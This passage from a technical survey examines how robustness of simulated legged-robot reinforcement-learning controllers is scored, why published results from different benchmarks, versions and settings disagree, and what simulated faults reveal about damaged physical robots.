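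Kong and colleagues report that CompFlow matches or outperforms strong competing methods across several benchmarks with shifted dynamics. Their theory of why the exploration helps is harder to apply to legged robots because it assumes $\gamma L_p < 1$, where $L_p$ bounds the factor by which the distance between two nearby states can grow in one step. At $\gamma = 0.99$, that distance must grow by less than about 1 per cent per step. A body that balances with its centre of mass 0.6 metres up, like the Hopper, topples at a rate of $\sqrt{9.81/0.6} \approx 4$ per second, so a small lean grows by roughly 3 per cent in each 0.008-second step, which exceeds that limit.

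Distance also does not measure how a difference affects the robot. A foot that lands 2 centimetres too low may trip a Walker2d, while a torso 2 centimetres further forward does not affect its gait. VGDF could distinguish these cases by comparing values, if its value estimates are already good enough on the altered robot.

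## Turning returns into robustness scores

Experimenters usually combine the returns from several altered robots into one score. Some scores measure how well the altered robots still move, and others measure how much worse they move than the original robot, so two reasonable scores can rank controllers differently for robustness.

### Six scores and a worked example

Let $J_f$ be a controller's mean return on a robot with a fault of size $f$, where $f = 0$ is the nominal robot. The simplest score is the raw return $J_f$ itself. Dividing it by the same controller's return on the nominal robot gives the share retained:

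$$\rho_f = \frac{J_f}{J_0}.$$

A normalised score places the return on a scale that runs from a random controller ($J_r$) to an expert ($J_e$):

$$\text{NS} = 100 \times \frac{J_f - J_r}{J_e - J_r}.$$

For a set of $n$ altered robots, the average and worst-case scores are

$$J_{\text{avg}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} J_{f_i}, \qquad J_{\text{worst}} = \min_i J_{f_i}.$$

If the fault grows along a single scale up to a size $F$, an experimenter can also plot return against fault size and take the area under the curve,

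$$A = \frac{1}{F}\int_0^F J_f \, df,$$

where dividing by $F$ turns the area into the curve's mean height.

Suppose a moderate fault cuts HalfCheetah controller A's return from 10,000 on the unaltered robot to 5,000, and controller B's from 4,000 to 3,600. B retains 90 per cent of its return and A only 50 per cent, but A still has the higher return on the damaged robot. Now suppose a fault twice as large reduces A's return to 1,000 and B's to 3,000.

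| Score | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Raw return, moderate fault | 5,000 | 3,600 |
| Share retained, moderate fault | 50% | 90% |
| Average over both altered robots | 3,000 | 3,300 |
| Worst case | 1,000 | 3,000 |
| Area under the curve | 5,250 | 3,550 |

A scores higher on raw return and area, and B scores higher on the other three measures. A has the larger area because the area includes the nominal robot, which the average leaves out. Normalising would not change the order on any single robot, since it shifts and scales both returns by the same amounts. The share retained can change the order because it divides each controller's return by that controller's own return on the nominal robot, so a controller can raise its share by running more slowly on the nominal robot.

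The area also depends on the scale the experimenter uses to measure the fault. Doubling a robot's mass moves it twice as far from normal as halving it does on a linear scale, but equally far on a logarithmic scale. Light robots therefore count for more on a logarithmic scale than on a linear one.

### What a motionless robot earns

Suppose a Hopper normally scores 3,800 points, and a fault leaves it upright but unable to move forward. It still earns 1,000 points from the survival bonus, or 26 per cent of its normal return. A Hopper that keeps hopping at full speed reaches 1,000 points after 263 steps, or 2.1 seconds.

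HalfCheetah has no such bonus, so a moderate fault lowers its return roughly in line with the loss of speed. Its return can also drop below zero, which makes the share of return retained meaningless.

Normalised scores have the same problem. *Cross-Domain Offline Policy Adaptation via Selective Transition Correction* (2026) lists the random and expert returns it uses for altered robots. With its references for resized robots, a motionless Hopper would score 31 out of 100, a motionless Walker2d 22 and a motionless HalfCheetah 2, for an average of 18. Reporting the distance travelled and the episode length with the score would reveal such cases. Packer and colleagues avoided the problem by counting how often the robot covered 20 metres.

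### Five algorithms, scored two ways

Zouitine and colleagues used their suite, RRLS, to measure both worst-case and average scores. They trained five algorithms on five robots for five million steps, with ten random seeds each. A seed fixes the random choices in one training run. The robots were Ant, HalfCheetah, Hopper, Walker2d and HumanoidStandup, a humanoid that has to get up from the floor.

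The test robots form an even grid over three physical parameters, which are friction and two masses for the three planar robots and three masses for the other two. Ten values per parameter, for example, would give 1,000 test robots. Each controller ran for five episodes on every robot. The mass ranges of the planar robots are skewed towards light robots, while most of the altered Ants are much heavier than the nominal one.

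The algorithms are:

- TD3, which trains only on the nominal robot. The other four build on it.
- Domain randomisation, which aims for the highest average return over the uncertainty set.
- M2TD3, which learns how the value of an action depends on the robot's physical parameters. It searches for the parameters that hurt the controller most and trains the controller against them.
- RARL, the adversarial method of Pinto and colleagues. Their adversary pushes on the robot's body, and RRLS also lets an adversary change the physical parameters.
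- NR-MDP, whose adversary interferes with the motor commands instead. The robot carries out a weighted average of the controller's command and the adversary's.

M2TD3 comes from Tanabe, Fukuchi and colleagues (2022), in *Max-Min Off-Policy Actor-Critic Method*. They assume that the physics stays fixed within an episode, as on a robot that wears out slowly. The value function $Q(s, a, \omega)$ takes the parameters $\omega$ as an input, which is possible because the simulator reports them during training. The controller never sees them. Training then solves

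$$\max_{\pi}\; \min_{k}\; \mathbb{E}_s\big[\,Q(s, \pi(s), \omega_k)\,\big],$$

where $\omega_1, \omega_2, \ldots$ are several guesses at the worst parameters (five in the RRLS experiments). Each update moves the controller to raise the value under the currently worst guess, and moves that guess to lower it.

With only one guess at the worst-case robot, the controller could become robust to robots similar to that guess and stay weak on others. Tanabe and colleagues therefore keep several guesses, and replace one with a random guess if it gets too close to another or is rarely the worst of the set. The search still relies on a learned value function, so it can miss a robot on which the controller performs badly if the network overestimates that robot's value.

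The table gives each algorithm's worst-case return, followed by its average return over the grid.

| | Ant | HalfCheetah | Hopper | HumanoidStandup | Walker2d |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TD3 | −124 / 2,600 | −546 / 2,351 | 69 / 733 | 64,577 / 100,533 | 114 / 2,965 |
| Domain randomisation | 20 / 7,501 | 2,211 / 6,170 | 245 / 1,688 | 64,887 / 110,940 | 1,318 / 4,611 |
| M2TD3 | 2,323 / 5,577 | 2,032 / 4,001 | 274 / 1,193 | 71,901 / 109,598 | 2,214 / 4,311 |
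| RARL | 960 / 4,651 | −212 / 207 | 170 / 276 | 67,822 / 104,765 | 360 / 2,493 |
| NR-MDP | −745 / 4,198 | −819 / 1,389 | 6 / 340 | 48,318 / 92,972 | 16 / 1,501 |

To combine robots with such different returns, Zouitine and colleagues set TD3 to 0 and M2TD3 to 1 on each robot:

$$z = \frac{v - v_{\text{TD3}}}{|v_{\text{M2TD3}} - v_{\text{TD3}}|}.$$

Averaging $z$ over the five robots gives the overall scores.

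| | Worst case | Average case |
|---|---|---|
| M2TD3 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Domain randomisation | 0.52 | 1.68 |
| RARL | 0.33 | −0.30 |
| TD3 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| NR-MDP | −0.58 | −0.58 |

M2TD3 leads in the worst case and domain randomisation leads on average, as expected from their training objectives. The difference is clearest on Ant, where domain randomisation averaged 7,501 over the grid but scored only 20 on its worst robot. M2TD3's average was about a quarter lower, but its worst-case score was 2,323. On HalfCheetah, domain randomisation did at least as well as M2TD3 on both measures. Zouitine and colleagues suggest that HalfCheetah is stable enough not to need cautious training.

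RARL scores higher than TD3 in the worst case but lower on average. One possible reason is that RARL trains against disturbances that change at every step, while each test robot's physics stays fixed. It may also have needed more training, since its return on Walker2d settled only towards the end of the five million steps.

Zouitine and colleagues write that RARL beat domain randomisation in the worst case on HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker2d, but in their figures it lost on those three and won on the other two. They also name HumanoidStandup as the only robot on which RARL had a better average than TD3, but RARL also had a better average on Ant.

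NR-MDP's results show that a controller can be robust to one kind of disturbance but not another. Against its own adversary, the method scored 10,990 on HalfCheetah and 3,140 on Hopper, but on the grid it averaged 1,389 and 340. Training against corrupted motor commands evidently did little to prepare the controllers for changed masses and friction.

A score of 1 can also mean poor performance on some robots. M2TD3's winning score on the Hopper came from a worst-case return of 274, so the robot probably fell within about two seconds. A controller that kept every Hopper in the grid standing still would earn 1,000, a normalised score of 4.6, though it is unclear whether any single controller could do that. On HalfCheetah, sending no commands would earn about 0 points, a normalised score of 0.21, which is better than RARL's 0.13.

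Worst-case scores also contain two opposing errors. The grid may miss the true worst robot, which makes the score too high. But the lowest of many five-episode averages is low partly by chance, which makes the score too low. Picking the best of several gaits creates the same kind of bias in the opposite direction.

### Dividing by an uncertain gap

The normalised score uses the gap between M2TD3 and TD3 as its unit, and dividing by a small gap magnifies noise. In the worst case on HalfCheetah, the gap is 2,578 points and M2TD3's returns have a standard deviation of 410 between runs, or 0.16 units. On HumanoidStandup, the gap is 7,324 and the standard deviation is 24,317, or 3.32 units. The returns there vary by about a third of their mean, which is noisy but not extreme, and the 3.32 is so large because the two reference algorithms scored almost the same.

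The gap is also uncertain. With ten runs per algorithm, a 95 per cent confidence interval for the HumanoidStandup gap extends from about −12,000 to 27,000, so the data do not establish which reference algorithm is better.

If M2TD3's mean were 65,577 instead of 71,901, a change of less than one standard error, the gap would shrink to 1,000 points. RARL's score on this robot would rise from 0.44 to 3.24, and NR-MDP's would fall from −2.22 to −16.3. RARL's overall worst-case score would become 0.89 and domain randomisation's 0.57, reversing their order even though neither algorithm's returns had changed.

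Averaging over robots gives the noisiest robot a large influence on the overall score. HumanoidStandup accounts for three-quarters of NR-MDP's negative overall score in the worst case and two-fifths of M2TD3's lead over domain randomisation. Zouitine and colleagues note the high variation on this robot and warn against firm comparisons there. They also publish the raw returns, which readers need to trace the problem to the small gap.

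### Whose expert scores 100?

Scaling scores from a random controller's return to an expert's usually gives a wider gap between the two reference returns, but the evaluator has to choose whether the expert is a controller trained on the altered robot or on the nominal one.

If the reference is an expert on the altered robot, the score measures how close the controller comes to roughly the best the damaged body can still do. Severe damage can make a high score easy to reach. For example, if the best known controller for a Hopper with a dead foot motor only stands still, any controller that does the same scores 100. With a nominal expert as the reference, 100 means healthy performance. The score then measures how much of that performance the damaged robot keeps, but it also penalizes the controller for losses that no controller could avoid.

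ODRL, the benchmark by Lyu and colleagues, scores a controller on an altered robot using a random return and an expert return listed for that task. Its expert recordings for altered legged robots come from SAC controllers trained only on the altered robot, so a score of 100 probably means matching such a controller.

*Selective Transition Correction* uses ODRL's formula and also describes its references as returns in the target domain. But the expert returns it lists seem to mix the two choices.

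| Expert return | Gravity | Resized parts | Friction |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 9,509.15 | 12,135.00 | 7,357.07 |
| Hopper | 3,234.30 | 3,234.30 | 3,234.30 |
| Walker2d | 5,194.71 | 4,592.30 | 4,229.35 |
| Ant | 4,317.07 | 5,139.83 | 8,301.34 |

The three different Hoppers all have the same expert return, 3,234.30, which is D4RL's value for the nominal Hopper. Experts trained separately on each Hopper would not agree to the second decimal place. The entries for the resized HalfCheetah and Walker2d also match D4RL's nominal values, so a score of 100 for these robots apparently means expert performance on the unaltered robot.

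The choice greatly affects the scores. By these references, a return of 6,000 on an altered HalfCheetah scores 82 for a change in friction, 64 for a change in gravity and 51 for a change in the size of a body part. Nobody can tell from the scores alone whether the controller handled the resized robot worse or was scored against a higher reference.

When the altered robots only supply training data, the natural reference for scoring is an expert on the standard robot, because that is the robot used for testing. *Dual-Robust Cross-Domain Offline Reinforcement Learning Against Dynamics Shifts* (2025) tests its controllers on the standard robots and, like Wen and colleagues, uses D4RL's normalised score.

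### Seeds, confidence intervals and the interquartile mean

Two training runs of the same algorithm can produce very different controllers. More test episodes measure each controller more precisely, but only more training runs show how reliable the algorithm is. If the scores from $n$ runs have mean $\bar J$ and standard deviation $s$, the usual 95 per cent confidence interval for the algorithm's mean is

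$$\bar J \pm t_{n-1}\,\frac{s}{\sqrt{n}},$$

where $t_{n-1}$ is a constant that grows as the number of runs shrinks. The interval extends $2.5s$ either side of the mean for three runs, $1.2s$ for five and $0.7s$ for ten. The formula assumes roughly bell-shaped scores, which is doubtful when some runs learn to walk and others fall over.

The RRLS results have fewer clear winners than the overall scores suggest. On Walker2d, M2TD3 leads domain randomisation by 896 points in worst-case return, but the interval runs from about −150 to 1,940. The intervals for Hopper, HalfCheetah and HumanoidStandup also include zero, so only M2TD3's lead on Ant is clear. Domain randomisation has a clear lead in average return on Ant, HalfCheetah and Hopper.

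The figure after a plus-or-minus sign can be a standard deviation rather than a confidence interval. Zouitine and colleagues report domain randomisation's overall worst-case score as 0.52 ± 1.16, where 1.16 is the average of the standard deviations on the five robots. The standard error of the overall score is about 0.27, not counting uncertainty in the two reference algorithms.

The interquartile mean is the average of the scores left after dropping the lowest and highest quarters. It is less sensitive to unusual runs than the ordinary mean and uses more of the data than the median. With only five runs per robot there is little to trim, so experimenters often pool runs from several robots. Pooling requires normalised scores, so the result again depends on the choice of references.

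The interquartile mean drops the lowest quarter of scores, so it can hide the failures that matter in a robustness test. If four training runs produce Hoppers that score 3,000 and a fifth produces one that scores 200, the ordinary mean is 2,440 but the interquartile mean is 3,000. Anyone who can train only once would want to know about the run that failed. Plotting every run, or at least stating how many failed, keeps that information.

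Varying the seed also captures only some of the randomness in an experiment. Won and colleagues trained five controllers per setting, all on the same 5,000 transitions from the altered robot. In one version, these transitions came from two episodes by a half-trained controller and three by an expert. The spread between the five controllers shows how much training varies, but not how the result would change with five other episodes.

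Differences in set-up can affect scores even more. *GEM* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that learns from recordings, proposes many candidate actions at each step and carries out the one it rates highest. The main results give the method a score of 100.1 on one standard Hopper recording, but an appendix gives 74.9 on the same recording, with a standard deviation of 0.5 over three seeds. Chance differences between seeds are unlikely to explain a 25-point gap, so the cause is probably a difference in settings or testing.

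### When every controller scores zero

Wang and colleagues also tested their trained controllers, without retraining, on robots with scaled body masses. In the AntMaze tasks, an Ant has to find its way through a maze and earns a reward only for reaching the goal. Every method scored close to zero on these tasks, including simple imitation of the recorded actions. The researchers concluded that the test was uninformative for AntMaze and did not treat the low scores as a failure of the algorithms.

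If every controller scores zero on a test, the scores cannot rank them, because a controller that almost reaches the goal gets the same zero as one that falls over at the start. On HalfCheetah, by contrast, a controller that covers half the distance still earns about half the reward.

The nominal robot, whose masses are unaltered, provides a simple check. The same method averaged 66 points on it in the main AntMaze benchmark. If the method also scored near zero at normal mass in the mass-scaling test, the test set-up was at fault, not the altered masses. If it scored near 66 at normal mass and zero at every other mass, the mass changes were probably too large, and smaller ones would be needed to compare the controllers.

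## When results from different suites can be compared

H2O, the method that uses DARC's classifiers to weight each recorded transition, has two published scores on what looks like the same test. In both, HalfCheetah's back thigh can barely move, and the recorded data is D4RL's medium-quality dataset from the healthy robot. *Cross-Domain Policy Adaptation via Value-Guided Data Filtering* (2023) reports a mean return of 5,761. Kong and colleagues (2025) report 4,572, 21 per cent lower.

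### Why H2O has two scores

The table lists what each paper discloses about its test.

| | Value-guided filtering paper | Kong and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| H2O's return | 5,761 ± 148 | 4,572 ± 84 |
| Back thigh's range | −0.0052 to 0.0105 radians | "almost immobilized", no figures |
| Environment version | HalfCheetah-v2 | not stated |
| Steps on the altered robot | 100,000 | 40,000 |
| Training updates | 1,000,000 | 400,000 |
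| Weight of H2O's penalty | not stated | 10 |
| Training runs | 5 | not stated |

Chance is the easiest explanation to rule out for the gap of 1,189 points. The gap is about 16 standard errors if both papers used five runs, and about 14 if the later paper used only three.

The data budget is the largest known difference. Neither paper ran H2O with both budgets, so the effect of the smaller budget on its return is unknown. The 2023 paper varied the budget for other methods, on a PyBullet HalfCheetah with restricted front joints. Using five times as much data from both robots raised VGDF's return from 770 to 808 and DARC's from 304 to 679. H2O relies on the same kind of classifiers as DARC, so it may also need more data than VGDF.

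VGDF with imitation also appears in both papers, and its return on the locked thigh fell 13 per cent, from 4,834 to 4,207. A harder fault or shorter training could have lowered both methods' returns. H2O's larger drop may mean it is more sensitive to those changes, or that the two papers ran different versions of it.

There is good reason to suspect different versions. H2O's designers intended it for a live source robot and a recorded target robot, and both of these tests reverse that. Lyu and colleagues had to rewrite the method's objective to make the same switch. The original includes the penalty

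$$\beta\Big(\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\text{src},\,\tilde a\sim\pi}\big[\tilde\omega\, Q(s,\tilde a)\big]-\mathbb{E}_{\text{tar}}\big[Q(s,a)\big]\Big),$$

and the rewritten version has

$$\beta\Big(\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\text{src},\,\tilde a\sim\pi}\big[\omega\, Q(s,\tilde a)\big]-\mathbb{E}_{\text{src}}\big[\omega\, Q(s,a)\big]\Big).$$

The weights $\tilde\omega$ and $\omega$ come from the classifiers. Training minimises the penalty, so the first term lowers the estimated value of the controller's own choices, and the second raises the estimated value of recorded actions. Those recorded actions come from the target robot in the original but from the source robot in the rewritten version, so a large $\beta$ in the rewritten version pulls the controller towards actions that suited a healthy thigh.

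Lyu and colleagues set $\beta$ to 10 because it worked better than the 0.01 that H2O's designers recommend. Kong and colleagues also used 10. The 2023 paper follows the original implementation but doesn't state its value of $\beta$. If it used 0.01, its penalty was a thousand times weaker than theirs.

The joint range is harder to assess because Kong and colleagues don't report the range they used for their "extreme" tests. They started from ODRL, whose hardest thigh setting leaves 18 degrees of movement, and narrowed the range further. A thigh joint with 5 degrees of movement would be a different fault from one with 0.9 degrees, and it's unclear which would be harder for the controller, since a nearly rigid joint can act as a brace.

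Judging from the disclosed differences, the shorter training seems the most likely reason the results differ, followed by H2O's penalty. This is a weak guess without a rerun, which could test it by changing one of the two at a time.

The later paper's main results also include an H2O return of 5,019 for a HalfCheetah with a "kinematic" fault, using the same medium-quality recording. The appendix describes that fault as a restricted foot joint, so 5,019 is the wrong number to compare with 5,761, even though it looks like a closer match.

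### Whether the rankings agree

Two papers can report different returns and still rank the methods in the same order. The table compares three methods on the locked thigh and on a HalfCheetah with shrunken thighs, again using the "extreme" tests from the later paper.

| | Locked thigh, 2023 | Locked thigh, 2025 | Shrunken thighs, 2023 | Shrunken thighs, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H2O | 5,761 | 4,572 | 3,023 | 1,277 |
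| VGDF with imitation | 4,834 | 4,207 | 3,910 | 1,014 |
| Simple mixing | 2,439 | 4,650 | 2,211 | 1,199 |

H2O scores higher than VGDF on the locked thigh in both papers. On the shrunken thighs, VGDF scores 887 points higher than H2O in the 2023 paper but 263 points lower in the 2025 paper. Simple mixing also changes rank on the locked thigh, from last by a wide margin in the 2023 paper to first by a narrow one in the 2025 paper.

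Part of the reason is that "simple mixing" refers to two algorithms. The 2023 version, equal mixing, trained on the old data with CQL, which lowers the value of actions missing from a recording. The 2025 version, BC-SAC, trained SAC on all the data and added a term for imitating the recorded actions. In the later paper, SAC with no old data scored 2,331 on the locked thigh after 40,000 steps. The 2023 baseline scored about the same with a million old transitions and more practice, so it probably made poor use of the old data.

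Kong and colleagues reran H2O, VGDF and PAR alongside BC-SAC on 27 combinations of robot, alteration and recording, which is close to an independent check of the earlier methods. BC-SAC averaged 1,920, VGDF 1,868, PAR 1,803 and H2O 1,783. This agrees with ODRL's finding that unfiltered mixing is hard to beat, and weakens the case that VGDF, PAR and H2O gain much from measuring the difference between robots.

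CompFlow, Kong and colleagues' method, averaged 2,193. About 85 per cent of its lead over BC-SAC comes from HalfCheetah, because the average uses raw returns and HalfCheetah's are the largest. The researchers also tried three exploration strengths and two filtering ratios for CompFlow, while the competing methods ran with recommended settings. If all six combinations were equally good and the researchers picked the best for each task, chance alone would raise CompFlow's average by about 1.3 standard errors.

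Some of these tests can't be used to rank the methods. On a Hopper with its foot restricted to ±9 degrees, every method that used old data averaged between 934 and 1,031 on each of the three recordings, close to the 1,000 that a motionless Hopper earns. H2O scored 2,435 on the Hopper in the 2023 paper, even though that robot sounds more badly damaged.

It is not always clear which altered robot was tested. The 2023 results with recorded source data include a Hopper with "short feet" and a Walker2d with a "broken right thigh", but the appendix describes a Hopper with a big head and a Walker2d with a broken right foot. These may be four different robots, or two robots with the wrong labels. HalfCheetah's label matches its description, so this problem doesn't affect the HalfCheetah thigh comparison.

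### Gym and Gymnasium versions

The Farama Foundation's documentation lists past changes to the HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker2d environments. Gym introduced v2 and v3 of these environments, and Gymnasium added v5. The bindings in the table are the code a Python program uses to call the simulator.

| Version | Main changes | Effect on a robustness test |
|---|---|---|
| v2 | Uses the `mujoco-py` bindings | The basis of many older results |
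| v3 | Accepts settings for the reward, starting noise and model file | None at the default settings |
| v4 | Uses the official MuJoCo bindings, version 2.1.3 or later; drops the model-file setting | Slightly different body masses |
| v5 | Requires MuJoCo 2.3.3 or later; restores the model-file setting; pays the survival bonus only to a healthy robot; gives Walker2d's feet equal friction | Different grip on Walker2d; usually at most one point per fall from the bonus |

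The new bindings matter because v2 can run on simulators that predate MuJoCo's corrected capsule masses, and v4 cannot. The correction makes the Hopper about 3 per cent heavier. That is much less than most deliberate changes of mass, but it could make the robot fall if its gait is already barely stable. The correction hardly changes HalfCheetah, so a version difference is unlikely to explain much of H2O's gap.

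Because v4 has no setting for the model file, an experimenter who wants an altered robot has to replace the packaged file or overwrite constants after loading it. For changes to HalfCheetah's mass, the two methods produce different robots, because the compiler rescales the masses in the file to a fixed total but does not rescale values overwritten later.

The survival bonus could affect scores far more in a test without early termination. Before v5, a Hopper or Walker2d received the bonus even on the step when it became unhealthy. The episode normally ended there, so the mistake added only one point. But if the experimenter's own code ignores the end signal and keeps stepping the environment, the old version adds the bonus at every step. A Hopper lying on the floor could then collect nearly 1,000 points.

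The change to Walker2d's foot friction in v5 is the one most likely to affect a robustness result. Before v5, the left foot had a friction coefficient of 1.9 and the right foot 0.9. Setting both to 1.9 slightly more than doubled the right foot's friction, and ODRL treats doubled friction as a test in its own right. Many experiments with a broken Walker2d restrict the right foot, so a controller that drags that stiff foot might slide on v4 but stumble on v5.

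Recorded data can introduce this difference into a test unnoticed. D4RL's Walker2d recordings come from the older robot. If an experimenter combines them with online training on a v5 robot with a broken joint, the two robots will differ in the right foot's grip as well as the joint, and a method that filters old data will respond to both differences.

Copying an edit between MuJoCo versions can also cause errors. Liu and Long specify the position of Hopper's restricted hip joint as 1.05 metres above the ground. Later versions accept only positions relative to the body that contains the joint, so pasting the whole line into a newer model file could put the hip's pivot about a metre too high. Changing only the `range` numbers avoids this.

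### Two Hoppers, different winners

Environments with the same name can have larger differences than these. Voelcker and colleagues tested whether conclusions about algorithms carry over from Gym's Hopper to the DeepMind Control Suite's Hopper, with both robots undamaged. The DeepMind version has an extra joint, doesn't end episodes early, and gives a reward between 0 and 1 per step.

One study compared the returns of three algorithms over 30 training runs. SAC learns a policy directly, while MBPO (model-based policy optimisation) and ALM (aligned latent models) also learn to predict how the robot will move. On Gym's Hopper, the two model-based algorithms did as well as SAC or better. On DeepMind's Hopper, SAC struggled and the other two earned no reward, so results from the two suites would lead to opposite choices of algorithm.

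The lack of early termination was an obvious possible explanation for why MBPO and ALM failed on the DeepMind robot, because termination stops a fallen robot from filling the training data with useless experience. Voelcker and colleagues therefore ran Gym's Hopper without it. MBPO struggled, but SAC and ALM earned about as much reward as before. The lack of termination may therefore explain MBPO's failure on the DeepMind robot, but it can't explain ALM's. The extra joint and the different reward are still possible explanations, and the experiment didn't separate their effects.

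The algorithms' settings may also explain the result. They all came from work on Gym's Hopper, and the researchers kept them the same everywhere. Moderate tuning didn't fix MBPO or ALM, though a larger search might have. The result doesn't count against model-based learning in general, since Voelcker and colleagues point out that TD-MPC2, another model-based algorithm, does well on the DeepMind Hopper.

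The fourth algorithm, DIAYN ("diversity is all you need"), learns behaviours that a discriminator can tell apart, with no reward for running. Its designers reported a variety of hopping movements on Gym's Hopper. On DeepMind's Hopper, Voelcker and colleagues mostly got distinct poses, which the robot reached within 50 to 100 steps and then held. The discriminator can easily recognise a pose, and lying down isn't penalised because episodes don't end when the robot falls. The difference from the Gym results was clear, although they judged it from pictures of eight of the 20 behaviours.

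This matters for methods that choose among several gaits after a fault, because many of them also reward a controller for being recognisable. SMERL gives this bonus only to gaits with a high return, which should exclude most poses. Without this condition, a method might learn useful spare gaits in one suite but only different lying positions in another.

If the ranking of methods can reverse between two unaltered versions of Hopper, returns from altered robots in Brax, PyBullet and MuJoCo give little basis for ranking methods across those simulators. Each experiment can still show which method did better on the robots it tested.

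### Attempts at a common standard

A shared set of robots such as ODRL removes some of the problems above, but users can still change the test conditions. Kong and colleagues took most of their robots from ODRL at the "hard" level, but they cut the practice from 100,000 steps to 40,000 and added the more extreme robots without fully specifying them, so their scores are not directly comparable with ODRL's.

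ODRL also covers only some kinds of damage. None of its legged robots has a dead or weakened motor, and their mass changes only as a side effect of changes in size. Lyu and colleagues note that real robots may face several changes at once, but their tests don't combine them.

*Robust Gymnasium* (Gu, Shi and colleagues, 2025) is broader, with more than 60 tasks that include control, robotics and problems with several agents. Disturbances can affect the controller's observations, its actions or the environment, and they can be random or chosen by an adversary. Gu and colleagues found serious weaknesses in both standard and robust algorithms.

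Noise in the observations resembles a bad sensor, and interference with actions can resemble a weak motor or an unreliable cable. Neither can reproduce a locked joint or a missing part of a leg, because these faults change how the body moves under a correct command. An experimenter has to introduce them as changes to the environment by editing the robot, which raises the same questions about ranges, masses and versions. A high score under noisy observations or actions is therefore poor evidence of how a controller will handle a locked joint.

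In *Characterising the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control using Disturbance Injection*, Glossop, Panerati and colleagues (2022) injected disturbances into observations, actions and dynamics, and found that ordinary algorithms performed about as well as ones designed to be robust. Both kinds performed better with disturbed actions than with disturbed observations or dynamics.

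The study used safe-control-gym, which simulates a pole on a cart and small quadrotors. These systems have no legs, so the study doesn't test joint faults, missing limbs or changes in ground contact. Its result also doesn't carry over to RRLS, where domain randomisation and M2TD3 had much higher average returns than ordinary TD3 across altered masses and friction. Both findings can be right, because a controller that constantly corrects small errors may already handle a push or a noisy command, while a robot with a very different body weight may need a gait that ordinary training never produced.

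### Conditions for a valid comparison

A direct comparison of two scores needs the following:

- The altered robots match in their model files and compiled masses. A label is too little, as the 2023 paper's "broken right thigh" shows, and so is Kong and colleagues' description of a thigh as "almost immobilized".
- The simulator and environment versions match, including those behind any recordings. Otherwise Walker2d's right foot can gain or lose half its friction unannounced.
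- The altered robot has the same role. *Dual-Robust Cross-Domain Offline Reinforcement Learning Against Dynamics Shifts* uses the familiar locked thigh on the source robot, so its scores describe a healthy HalfCheetah.
- The controllers get the same amount of data and training. H2O had 100,000 practice steps in one test and 40,000 in the other.
- The algorithms match in their objectives and settings, and each method gets a similar amount of tuning. H2O's rewritten penalty and the two kinds of "simple mixing" fail this condition.
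- The scores use the same reward, ending rule and reference returns, and leave room for methods to differ. DeepMind's Hopper fails the first part, and the Hopper on which every method scored about 1,000 fails the last.

Severity labels can't replace the first condition, because the thigh range that Qiao and colleagues call "medium" is far narrower than ODRL's "hard" range. When the conditions aren't met, running both methods on the same set of robots is safer than trying to correct the published scores.

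## What simulated faults say about damaged physical robots

Several hardware tests show that controllers trained in simulation can drive physical robots with dead motors, locked joints and missing limbs. There is almost no direct evidence on whether a higher score on an altered HalfCheetah or Hopper predicts better performance on a damaged machine. These two simulated robots move only in a plane and don't represent any particular physical machine, so we have to infer from them to three-dimensional simulated robots, and then from those to hardware. Either inference could be wrong.

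### What the flat robots leave out

A quadruped that loses a leg has to keep its centre of mass above the triangle formed by its other three feet. HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker2d move only in a two-dimensional plane and can't fall sideways, so their controllers never need to learn this. These simulated robots also lack joints that swing a leg sideways. If a quadruped has three motors per leg, one of them for sideways movement, they can't reproduce a third of its possible motor failures.

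Physical robots often use their motors differently too. A HalfCheetah controller commands torques. In most of the hardware tests below, the controller commands a target angle $q^{\text{ref}}$ for each joint, usually as an offset from a default pose. A low-level controller then turns the target into a torque,

$$\tau = K_p\,(q^{\text{ref}} - q) - K_d\,\dot q,$$

where $q$ and $\dot q$ are the joint's angle and speed, and $K_p$ and $K_d$ are fixed gains. Setting $\tau$ to zero makes the joint limp, as torque masking does on the flat robots. Setting the commanded offset to zero makes the joint hold its default angle, which is nearly the opposite fault.

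The standard planar robots also leave out delay, carrying out each command immediately. In *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection*, Cha, Cha and colleagues (2026) name motor behaviour and communication delay as the main reasons simulation-trained controllers fail on legged hardware. They also list inaccurate models of ground contact. At the toppling rate estimated earlier for the Hopper, a small lean grows by about 8 per cent in 20 milliseconds, so even a short delay calls for a larger correction, and that correction may depend on a motor that no longer works.

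The usual tests also leave the sensors intact, although a cut cable could disable both a joint's motor and its angle sensor. Some tests disable two joints, but few combine different kinds of fault. The simulated faults are either constant or sudden, whereas a worn gearbox deteriorates over weeks. The healthy legs may also wear faster once they carry more of the load.

### A robot hand with one or two broken joints

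*Fault-Aware Robust Control via Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2020) comes closest to a direct comparison of simulated and physical faults. The researchers trained D'Claw, a robot hand with three fingers and nine joints, to turn a valve 180 degrees. A broken joint froze at a random angle and its sensor returned zero, so this test did include failed sensors. The researchers excluded angles that made the task impossible.

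The method alternates between training the controller with SAC and searching for faults that lower its performance. The search tries each joint in turn, keeps the one whose failure lowers performance most, and then looks for the worst second joint to add. The controller receives a list of the broken joints. Without this list, training never produced a successful controller, so a physical robot would need a reliable way to detect which of its joints are broken.

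Both this controller and one trained with ordinary SAC went from simulation to the physical hand without fine-tuning. The fault-trained controller turned the valve with any single joint broken, while the ordinary one failed even when every joint worked. Yang and colleagues then tested pairs of broken joints in simulation and on the physical hand, with ten trials per case. The fault-trained controller coped with most pairs. Its simulated and physical success rates were, in their words, "pretty similar", but the ordinary controller's were not.

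This is encouraging for the fault-trained controller, but the comparison was by eye, with no correlation coefficient. Each case also had only ten trials, so seven successes are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 40 to 89 per cent. The ordinary controller's mismatch is weak evidence about faults, because that controller had already failed to transfer to the undamaged hand. In a separate test with random noise added to the commands, the fault-trained controller succeeded in 23 of 30 physical trials, compared with 3 of 30 for the ordinary controller, so part of its advantage was probably general robustness.

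Yang and colleagues tested the four-legged robot D'Kitty only in simulation, although the paper's abstract gives the impression that it took part in the physical tests. In those simulations, the fault-trained controller again succeeded more often with two joints broken. The researchers considered D'Kitty the harder case because a hand can avoid using a broken finger, while a quadruped still needs its damaged leg for balance. The physical result therefore comes from the hand, which doesn't have to balance.

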